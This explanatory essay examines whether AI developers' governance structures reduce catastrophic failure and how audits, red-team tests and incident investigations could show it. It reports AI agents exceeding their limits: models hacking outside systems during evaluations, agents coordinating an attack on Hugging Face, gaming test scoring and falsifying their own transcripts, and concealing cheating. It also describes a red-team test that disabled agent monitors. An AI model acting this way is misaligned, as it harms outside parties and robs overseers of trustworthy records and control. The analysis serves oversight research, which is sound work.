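# Do AI Developers' Governance Structures Reduce Catastrophic Failure? What Independent Audits and Adversarial Tests Can Show

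## Governance structures, catastrophic failure and the claim that one reduces the other

An AI developer's governance structure is the legal and organisational arrangement that determines who can appoint its directors, stop a release or overrule its managers on safety. In most large companies, shareholders and the board they elect hold these powers. Two frontier developers (companies whose models are among the most capable at the time) have given some of these powers to a body with a public purpose, which is a trust at Anthropic and a nonprofit foundation at OpenAI.

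Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) presents the trust as a way to make directors weigh the public's interest against investors' when the consequences of a decision "reach far beyond Anthropic". OpenAI's founders chose the nonprofit form in 2015 for a similar reason, to develop AI without an incentive to profit from it. Both arrangements rest on the causal claim that a developer with such a governance structure is less likely to bring about a catastrophe than the same developer would be without one.

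### What counts as a catastrophic failure

A catastrophic failure is an event that a developer's AI causes or enables and that brings mass casualties, very large damage or a lasting loss of human control over the system. Legislators have set numerical thresholds for the first two. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acted without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escaped the control of its developer or user. A frontier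 model is one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and the heaviest duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set the thresholds at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or the same $1 billion in damage.

These thresholds are low compared with the events that worry the developers. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has warned that AI could one day kill up to 8 billion people. By comparison, the NotPetya malware of 2017 did roughly $10 billion of damage without AI. However, the Californian definition is narrower than the general one in one respect, because it would not cover a model that copied itself permanently beyond its developer's reach but harmed nobody.

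### The structures in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both Delaware public benefit corporations. The directors of such a corporation must balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. A board may therefore put safety before profit, but the law does little to make it do so. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing, not members of the public whom the company has harmed, and in a listed company those stockholders need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Any extra protection must therefore come mostly from the bodies the two developers placed above the board.

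Anthropic's governance structure took its present form when the company listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one special Class T share, which elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The trustees can also remove those directors, but they cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, and they take no part in daily management. To stop a release, the trustees could only give advice or work through the directors they choose.

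The founders control the election of the remaining directors. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders hold, through a company named Founder LLC, a single Class F share with 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. That percentage stays fixed however many new shares Anthropic issues. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, so Dario Amodei, the chief executive, does not control it alone. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day period begins, after which the company takes the share back without payment. The trust would keep its seats, and ordinary shareholders would elect the other directors.

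Anthropic picked the first trustees. Since then, the sitting trustees have appointed new ones after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Under the original terms, each trustee serves for one year. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the trust, add in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that trustees may request any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. The company may withhold some of it, for instance to protect customers' confidences or to avoid an expense far out of proportion to the benefit. The trust has room for five trustees. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who comes from global health, is the chair, and the others include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reported that the physicist Christopher Stubbs joined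 in October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that this looks like a body for good corporate governance and not one for AI safety. The trustees' lack of technical background mostly supports his conclusion, though they can draw on other people's expertise.

The two members of the safety and risk committee on Anthropic's board are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, whom the trust appointed to the board, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Because the trust controls most of the board's seats, Nasdaq's rules treat Anthropic as a "controlled company" and excuse it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to seat its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee.

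Under the 2023 terms, a supermajority of stockholders could amend the trust arrangement without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority was to grow over time. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, Fried and Reiter, two Harvard legal scholars, call this a "kill switch", since investors could use it to end the trust and remove the directors it had appointed. The new share classes seem to have changed who can use it. Mowshowitz reads the registration statement as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them; employees hold a further class of share, Class E, whose votes on special matters are allocated almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. If he is right, the trust now depends less on the tolerance of outside investors and more on that of the people who run the company.

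OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later added a commercial subsidiary with a cap on investors' returns. In December 2024 it proposed to release the subsidiary from the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit's chairman withdrew the proposal in May 2025 after protests, including a public letter that asked two state attorneys general to intervene. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, recounts this history in the winter 2025 edition of its index. In October 2025, OpenAI completed a reorganisation that turned the subsidiary into OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and held a stake then worth about $130 billion.

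The Foundation appoints every director of the operating company and can veto major transactions. Its Safety and Security Committee can block any company action related to safety and security. Fried and Reiter write that the company's directors must ignore investors entirely on those matters, and investors have no kill switch. The committee, chaired by Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, has the final say on model releases, according to a Ukrainian news report, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026). On paper, then, OpenAI's guardians have more direct power over a dangerous release and a firmer hold on their position. But they are not very separate from the company, because all but one of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

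Google, Meta and xAI have no comparable body. The Future of Life Institute lists Google DeepMind and Meta as for-profit companies. xAI registered in Nevada as an ordinary company in March 2023, became a benefit corporation the following month and gave up that status in May 2024, though it continued to describe itself as one in court. It now belongs to SpaceX. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* notes that SpaceX's 2026 stock market listing concentrated power with Elon Musk. Founders with special voting shares also dominate shareholder votes at Meta and at Google's parent, Alphabet. Frontier developers are thus commonly insulated from ordinary investors, but Anthropic and OpenAI each also have a body, formally distinct from founders and managers, with its own power over directors or releases.

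### Structure, policy, procedure and culture

In discussions of AI, "governance" often means a safety policy, internal procedure or culture rather than structure. A safety policy might be a published commitment to test for certain dangerous capabilities before release. Internal procedure includes who signs off a release, how an engineer reports a fault and how quickly the report reaches the board. Culture is the habits and expectations that lead staff to raise a problem or keep quiet about it.

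A company can have any of these without the others. SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to publish a safety framework, so Meta must have a policy although it has no guardian body. Anthropic's draft prospectus lists "a culture that promotes a low-ego, truth-seeking environment" among the company's advantages, and no charter can create such a culture. The people who built that culture also designed the trust. If Anthropic has fewer accidents than its rivals, either the trust or the culture could be the reason. Confounders like culture, which affect both governance and safety, make simple comparisons of companies unreliable.

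### The exact question

Let p₁ be the probability that a developer causes at least one catastrophic failure in a year under its current structure. Let p₀ be the probability for the same developer under a different structure, starting the year with the same technology, money, founders and rivals. The effect of the current structure is the difference p₁ − p₀ or, in relative terms, the ratio p₁/p₀. A negative difference means that the current structure makes catastrophic failure less likely than the alternative would. Nobody can observe both probabilities, because the developer goes through the year only once.

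The comparison depends on which other structure p₀ refers to. For OpenAI, a realistic candidate is the one it planned in December 2024, a public benefit corporation free of the nonprofit's control. For xAI, it would be the benefit-corporation status it gave up. Anthropic's case is less obvious. If the trust were removed today and the Class F share left in place, the founders would presumably elect the whole board. The trust's effect would then be the difference between a board chosen mostly by trustees and one chosen by the founders, which may be much smaller than the difference between a board chosen by trustees and one chosen by profit-seeking investors.

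We also cannot assume that the effect is protective. The usual worry is that guardians will do too little, because they have no stake in the mission and face constant pressure from founders, investors and staff who hold equity. Fried and Reiter share that worry but argue that guardians may also do too much and end up "worse than useless". Their precedent is Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker, which Unilever bought in 2000 on terms that gave independent directors the power to protect its social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee, because they thought sales there were inconsistent with the mission. Unilever overrode them the next year and gave the licensee what it needed to sell permanently in Israel and the territories Israel controls. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in the OpenAI board's dismissal of its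 chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, which the board soon reversed. Two cases cannot show how often guardians backfire, and Fried and Reiter's judgement that OpenAI may have become less safe is conjecture. But the mechanism is plausible enough that p₁ could exceed p₀.

The question is also limited, because a governance structure can make one developer safer without making the world safer. During this episode, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft. Had they gone, the risk at OpenAI would have fallen, but much of it would have reappeared at Microsoft.

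### From structure to catastrophe

Governance structures, such as board seats, can affect catastrophic risks like cyberattacks only indirectly. For a structure to reduce catastrophic failure, it must change decisions, those decisions must improve safeguards, the safeguards must prevent hazardous events, and fewer hazardous events must lead to fewer catastrophes.

Suppose a developer learns shortly before a release that its new model gives useful help to someone who wants to make a pathogen. The guardian body matters at this stage if it leads the developer to do something it otherwise would not, such as postpone the release. An observer would look for votes, minutes, appointments and changed release dates, and for evidence of what management had intended beforehand. Some influence would leave no such trace, because managers may never propose something they expect the body to veto. The minutes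 of a powerful committee could therefore look the same as those of an inactive one.

A postponement helps only if engineers use the time to improve safeguards. They might train the model to refuse such requests, add a filter that catches them, or restrict access to trusted laboratories. The change would show up in before-and-after measurements of how often testers get past the filter, how long it takes them, and how many known faults remain open. Once the model is in use, better safeguards should mean that fewer attempts at misuse succeed and that the model evades its restrictions less often. Incident logs and reports of near misses (events that could have led to serious harm but did not) would record only the cases that somebody detects. Whether a hazardous event then grows into a catastrophe depends heavily on matters outside the developer's control, such as the attacker's competence and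 the speed of the public health response, and there are almost no cases of this last step to observe.

Effects shrink along such a chain. Suppose, as an invented example, that a guardian body raises the chance of a postponement from 10% to 30%, and that a postponement cuts the chance of inadequate safeguards from 50% to 20%. The overall chance of inadequate safeguards then falls from 47% to 41%. If a hazardous event follows in 10% of years with inadequate safeguards and 2% of years with adequate ones, its yearly probability falls from 5.76% to 5.28%. If one hazardous event in a hundred becomes a catastrophe, the structure prevents about five catastrophes per 100,000 company-years (one company-year is one developer operating for one year). Tripling the rate of postponement has reduced the risk of catastrophe by about 8%. Different numbers would change the result, and a body that replaced a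 reckless chief executive might improve many decisions at once. Still, showing that guardians changed a decision is not enough to show that they greatly reduced the risk.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the OpenAI nonprofit's board and its Safety and Security Committee in September 2026, asked outsiders to judge every developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results" in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). Outsiders can do this in several ways. In an independent audit, an outside party checks a developer's safety claims and practices using non-public information, which can include records of decisions and the state of safeguards. A model evaluation measures what a model can do, or tends to do, under set conditions. In an adversarial test, or red-teaming exercise, testers try to make the model or its safeguards fail. An incident investigation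 reconstructs how and why a hazardous event happened. Of these four methods, only audits and incident investigations can trace a fault back to the people who made the decisions, provided the developer opens its records.

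## How an independent audit of an AI developer is designed

An independent audit can trace a fault to the people responsible only if its design leads the auditor to those people and their records. Most outside assessments of AI developers rely instead on public information and publicly accessible products, according to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing*, their paper, proposes audits based on deep but secure access to a developer's confidential information. Miles Brundage, the lead author, runs AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits. Some of his co-authors work for organisations that assess developers, including METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models.

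An audit's designer must decide which claim to check and whether to examine a model, a product or the whole company. The designer must also decide what the auditor may see, how long the work will last, which methods to use and how to word the conclusion. A narrow choice on any of these can leave governance out of the audit.

### The claim and the unit

An auditor can check a claim only if some observation could show it to be false, which rules out statements like "We take safety seriously." An auditor could check the claim that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the final say on model releases by listing the year's releases and looking for the committee's decision on each one. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify claims like this and to judge a company against its own policies, applicable regulations, and industry best practice. Their audits would cover deliberate misuse,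 unintended AI behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction.

A company's own policy is a poor standard for an audit if it requires little. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the company's "frontier compliance framework", which supplements its main safety policy, has no binding provisions on internal deployments. If Calvin is right, an auditor who checked only compliance with that framework would have to pass Anthropic even if its staff used a new model carelessly inside the company.

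An audit can examine a model (the trained network), a system (the model together with the filters, software and monitoring around it), or the whole company, including its people, computers and procedures. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines a part or a simplified version of something and draws a conclusion about the whole. They argue that risk comes from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices, and that a model can do harm even if the company never puts it into a product.

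Anthropic's own incidents show how such an error could arise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations that an outside partner had built. The models ran without the safeguards used in the released versions, as is standard in such evaluations. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Suppose that an auditor had tested the safeguards on Anthropic's released models in early 2026 and correctly found that they blocked requests for help with hacking. The audit would have missed these incidents, and the auditor would have been wrong to conclude that Anthropic had the hacking risk under control. To find the fault, the auditor would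 have had to ask how Anthropic and its contractors check a test environment before they run a model without its safeguards.

Conversely, an auditor who read only policies and committee minutes might find the decision-making orderly but never learn that the filter the committee had approved was easy to bypass.

### Access, time and methods

Brundage and colleagues write that an auditor may need non-public material, including model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. How much the auditor should get depends on the scope of the audit and how much confidence it is supposed to give. A company could let only some of the auditors see the most sensitive material, on its own premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. An AI system could also analyse or summarise the material so that the auditors never handled it directly.

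An auditor with limited access has to rely on what the company tells it. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR measured the model's capabilities and used AI to review its reasoning, which helped establish that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR also gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" to fill in, and the answers made METR more confident that the measurements were not misleading, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The assessment covered a single model, and part of the assurance depended on OpenAI's staff answering accurately.

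The length of an audit matters especially for governance, because the decisions that show how it works are rare. METR's recent engagements have ranged from six days on a developer's premises to about eleven weeks of access to its data. Suppose that a developer faces an average of four contested release decisions a year (an invented figure) and that they fall at random. The chance that a visit lasting a fraction *t* of the year includes at least one is 1 − e^(−4t), which is about 6% for six days, 21% for three weeks and 57% for eleven weeks. Good records can make up for some of this, since an auditor can read the minutes of last year's disputes, but they help much less where managers settled the matter in conversation.

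Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues point out that changes to a model, the software around it or users' behaviour can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and to withdraw the finding automatically once those assumptions fail. Auditors can assess governance and safety culture in depth at intervals, because these change slowly. A new release or a serious incident should prompt an extra review, and automated monitoring should cover the parts that change daily.

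Auditors can read documents, interview staff, run their own tests and search records, but a search finds faults only in the records it covers. Anthropic first looked for incidents like the four above by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts of evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident, which dated from January. Anthropic noticed them in August 2026 while gathering material for METR, so preparing for an outside review exposed the gap before METR had examined the material. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. The wider search found no other incident of similar or greater severity.

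The last choice is how to word the conclusion. An auditor may believe that a company's conclusion is true without believing that the company has adequately supported it, and the two judgements are easy to confuse. In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion, but it had also seen non-public material and indicated that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

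To avoid such confusion, Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to use a standard structure covering the scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and any recommendations. The board, the executives and sometimes a regulator would receive the full text, while the public might see a summary or a redacted version. The board's copy may matter more for governance than the public one, because outside directors, such as those Anthropic's trust elects, otherwise learn about the company's safeguards largely from the managers they are supposed to supervise.

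### The four assurance levels

Two auditors can reach the same verdict on evidence of very different quality. Brundage and colleagues therefore grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The level describes how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, not how safe the company is. A reckless company could do better in an AAL-1 audit than a careful company does in a more thorough AAL-3 audit.

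At AAL-1, the auditor depends heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described this as the highest level in current practice and recommended it as a starting point for all frontier AI, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. An AAL-2 auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the whole company. They recommend that the developers closest to the state of the art aim for AAL-2 in the near term.

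Nobody can yet carry out an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit, for technical and organisational reasons. An AAL-4 auditor could rule out material deception by the company. By implication, an AAL-3 auditor would take much less on trust than today's auditors but could still be misled by a determined and well-organised deception.

The table below applies the levels to one governance claim, that a board committee approves every release. The example conclusions are invented, and the last column follows from the general description of each level.

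| Level | Basis of the audit | Example conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Tests of one system, and the company's own account of its procedures | "The product resisted our attacks. The company states that the committee approved it." | The committee never discussed the product, or a riskier model is in use inside the company |
| AAL-2 | More internal records, less reliance on statements, a view of the whole company | "Minutes and release logs show the committee's approval for every major release this year." | Staff withheld or rewrote some of the records |
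| AAL-3 | Few of the company's statements taken on trust | "Logs that we collected ourselves show no release without approval." | A coordinated deception that also covers the logs |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to exclude material deception | "The committee approved every release, and the company has not hidden any." | The committee approved something that it should have stopped |

The limit in the last cell remains even if the auditor has full access. An auditor could prove that a committee can stop releases, and does stop them, without learning whether its decisions make a catastrophe less likely.

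Each level should take more time and money than the last, because the auditor has to replace the company's statements with independently gathered evidence. Brundage and colleagues ask philanthropists, governments and developers to fund research that would make the two highest levels technically possible and cost-effective. They also want the leading companies to try AAL-3 methods early and AAL-4 methods later.

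### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) carried out between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR assessed each company by examining the AI agents that work inside it, meaning models that carry out tasks over many steps using software tools. METR wanted to know whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission, and how well such a deployment would withstand the company's security and monitoring.

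Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including raw chains of thought, the unedited text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. Each company also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its AI was improving. METR then wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which non-public details METR could disclose, it wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole, but they could redact their own information or withdraw from the pilot without any announcement.

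METR sorted the evidence into means (the harmful actions agents were capable of), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed given the safeguards in place). It concluded that agents at the time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but did not have the means to make those deployments highly robust. METR expected their plausible robustness to increase substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

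Part of the evidence came from an adversarial test inside Anthropic. A METR researcher spent three weeks there attacking the software that monitors the company's agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting as a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the researcher planned the attacks out of the monitors' view, which a real model could not do. METR (2026) explained in its June progress report that the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR therefore judged that current models would find the monitors very hard to defeat. That judgement depends on models continuing to think in text that someone can read.

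METR has since repeated this kind of test at OpenAI. In October 2026, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, finished three weeks of testing the company's internal monitoring and reported several novel vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. Such tests can show whether a monitor raises an alarm, but auditors would need a different exercise to learn who receives the alarm at night and whether that person is allowed to shut the agents down.

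METR's conclusion, which it qualified with the word "plausibly", was a judgement about what agents could do, based on test results, company information and public sources. METR had not observed a rogue deployment in progress at any of the four companies. Events since then make the judgement look reasonable. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although this happened during an evaluation and not during ordinary internal work.

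The pilot seems to fall between assurance levels AAL-1 and AAL-2. Its scope was the company, as AAL-2 requires, and METR had more direct access and editorial independence than in its earlier engagements. But much of what METR knew about internal use and monitoring came from the companies.

The pilot examined some internal procedure, namely how the companies monitor agents. METR's executive summary lists no board minutes, records of escalated concerns or tests of anyone's authority to stop a deployment. METR also deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between the four participants on capabilities or safety. It had a practical reason, since it needed all four to cooperate. Anthropic and OpenAI have guardian bodies above their boards and Google and Meta do not, so comparing them would have been natural, but the report is of little use for judging whether the companies with guardians controlled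 their agents better.

### The reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes periodic reports arguing that the catastrophic risk from its models is low, and METR has reviewed several of them, looking for weaknesses in the company's argument. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the claim that sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a "very low but not negligible" risk. METR read drafts of that report with and without redactions. For the report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, METR (2026) read the unredacted text and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. The draft internal review was the closest thing to a governance record in either audit, because METR could see in it how Anthropic had criticised its own argument.

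METR examined two sections of the August 2026 report, with very different access to each. One section concerned misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument into eight claims. Among them are that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong capabilities they could use covertly, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere would probably have been noticed. If it had not been, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore relies more on there being no hidden misalignment than on the company's ability to contain it.

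For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Such a review can expose a bad inference or a missing threat, but it can detect a false statement of fact only if the report contradicts itself or something the reviewers already know. The review therefore rates no higher than AAL-1 on the assurance scale, even though the reviewers saw a confidential document.

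The other section covered the danger that automated research and development speeds up the building of more capable AI. METR had much wider access for this section. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four researchers worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks. They analysed internal data from mid-August to late October and interviewed employees, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR also read the private version of the risk report.

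In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But it disagreed with Anthropic about the company's early-warning threshold, which METR thought those models could plausibly have crossed already.

Much of the disagreement seems to have been about whether AI had doubled the pace of Anthropic's research. Anthropic said in its public report that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not yet doubled the pace. The company was less definite in the confidential text, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was a factor of just under two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the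 leading indicators in the private report. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate, so METR's complaint was more about candour than arithmetic. METR could make it only because it had read both versions. No test of a model could have produced this audit finding about a company's conduct. The case also shows a weakness in using a sharp threshold as an early warning, because a company with an estimate of 1.97 can truthfully report that it has not reached the threshold.

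METR published its own estimate alongside the review, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. This does not measure how much AI speeds up research, although METR believed that AI's help explained much of the increase. Members of the METR team disagreed to some extent, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement, much as METR had to trust OpenAI's answers about GPT-5.

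Little of the material METR reviewed is about governance. The misalignment section of the August report runs from page 17 to beyond page 80, and only about one page of it describes how Anthropic reviews a model before using it internally. Jurkovic and colleagues had only the report to work from, so they could assess whether the procedure sounded adequate but could not compare it with the decisions staff had made. The report also describes changes to the governance and review of risk reports, but that passage takes up less than a page of the introduction, outside the two sections that METR reviewed.

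During the 11-week assessment, METR could question employees and examine internal data, but it mainly investigated whether Anthropic's capabilities were growing faster and how much of the growth was due to AI. An auditor with the same access could have asked when managers first saw an estimate close to two, who chose the public wording, and whether the trustees or the board's safety and risk committee knew about the private version. The answers would have been direct evidence on whether Anthropic's governance structure affects how the company responds to a warning sign.

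### The investigation after the Hugging Face attack

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days in total at OpenAI's premises investigating the July attack on Hugging Face, as they recount in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The original plan was for two days at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August to clear up questions about how it had assembled the datasets. They returned on 15 and 16 August, when OpenAI supplied a more comprehensive set of transcripts because they had pointed out gaps in the earlier one.

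The additional visits corrected at least one misunderstanding. Many of the agents' messages contained the word "PHASEONE", which the investigators had taken for a stage in a joint project. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had handed out hundreds of assignments to others. If the investigation had ended after two days, it might have wrongly described how the attack was organised.

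The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board, and about 1,300 extremely long transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. Three people could not read all of this in the time available, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as "often-unreliable". The AI classifier they used to sort messages was especially bad at distinguishing attempts to trick the test's scoring program from attempts to tamper with logs, so they merged the two categories. Even this brief investigation used roughly $400,000 worth of free credits for running AI models, by their estimate.

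The messages themselves show that agents OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating. The estimate that roughly 60% of the messages and files concerned Hugging Face at the height of the attack is less certain, because it depends on how well an AI sorted them. In a random sample of 30 agents' records, nine agents (30%) had received assignments that led back to the chief organiser, but with so small a sample the true share could easily be anywhere from about 15% to 49%.

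The agents also researched ways to falsify their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated showed a different command from the one the agent had run. All the falsification the investigators saw was small in scale, but auditors of AI developers can no longer assume that only people might alter the records. Brundage and colleagues define their highest assurance level by the auditor's ability to rule out deception by the company. In a case like this one, an investigator would also have to rule out deception by the company's agents.

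OpenAI set the scope. It asked the investigators to cover 26 June to 13 July and answer seven questions on matters such as the sequence of the agents' actions, how they collaborated, why they joined the attack and how they tampered with transcripts. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's investigation process and its plans to prevent a recurrence. The investigators did not see OpenAI's own report on the incident before publication and did not try to confirm its claims.

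The result is a detailed account of the agents with very little about the company. For instance, the investigators explained that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. They did not examine who had approved the test environment, when an employee first noticed something wrong, how quickly the news reached senior managers, or whether the Safety and Security Committee took part in the response. Records of these events would connect the incident to OpenAI's governance structure.

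For future investigations, METR wants outsiders to have deeper access so that they can run AI classifiers over training data and see how often similar behaviour occurred during training, according to The Decoder. It also wants developers to test whether parts of the training data caused the behaviour by removing them. These methods would help investigators explain why a model misbehaved, but not why the company failed to stop it.

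One detail in the investigation shows how closely the two questions are connected. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same time, although their batches had started at different times. The investigators did not know why. A time limit or a technical fault would suggest that the attack subsided by luck, whereas an order from an employee would be evidence that someone at OpenAI had noticed the problem and had the authority to act.

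## Who pays the auditor, sets the access and controls publication

OpenAI set the terms of the outside investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and most outsiders who see a developer's confidential information work under similar private contracts. Brundage and colleagues note that the public rarely sees the terms, and that developers can substantially influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what is published. Under such terms, even an honest and competent auditor can give the public too favourable a picture.

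### How the terms can bias the findings

A developer that chooses its own auditor can avoid those with a reputation for being strict. Auditors who want more work therefore have a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks them to be. Brundage and colleagues propose compulsory disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between developers and audit organisations, and standard terms that would stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor.

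A fee from the developer adds to the pressure on an auditor, but an auditor who takes no fee can still depend on the developer. METR raises its own money, and announced in August 2026 that it had received commitments of about $71 million in the previous six months. It accepts free use of AI companies' products but no other payment from the companies or their employees. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes METR's disclosure that this free use and its work on unreleased models give it an incentive to keep relations cordial. METR also shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with company employees. The field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide, so a rule against all such ties might exclude most of the competent auditors.

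Even an audit carried out without mistakes can miss faults outside its scope. In September 2026, METR assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 could accelerate AI research and development. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that METR's summary expressly excluded whether the model keeps to its intended goals. A customer who knew only that METR had evaluated the model before release could easily assume that the evaluation covered this too.

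Developers also narrow an audit's scope by allowing too little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to examine OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in five business days. The voluntary standard it follows, AEF-1, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. NPR reported that SecureBio cut back its plans and then received only four days.

An auditor may also see unrepresentative evidence. METR (2026) based its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol partly on internal incidents, shared by OpenAI, in which the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour. METR found this reassuring because it reasoned that if OpenAI was catching and reporting such behaviour, it would probably also catch more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. But METR could not tell from these incidents how many others OpenAI had missed or withheld. About two weeks later,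 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how a test was scored, so the attack does not refute METR's inference, but it shows that a developer can be candid about some incidents and still fail to prevent a serious one.

Interviews can reveal what documents leave out, because employees know which warnings their managers ignored and which written procedures staff do not follow. A developer that decides whom the auditor may interview can exclude those employees, even if it hands over every document.

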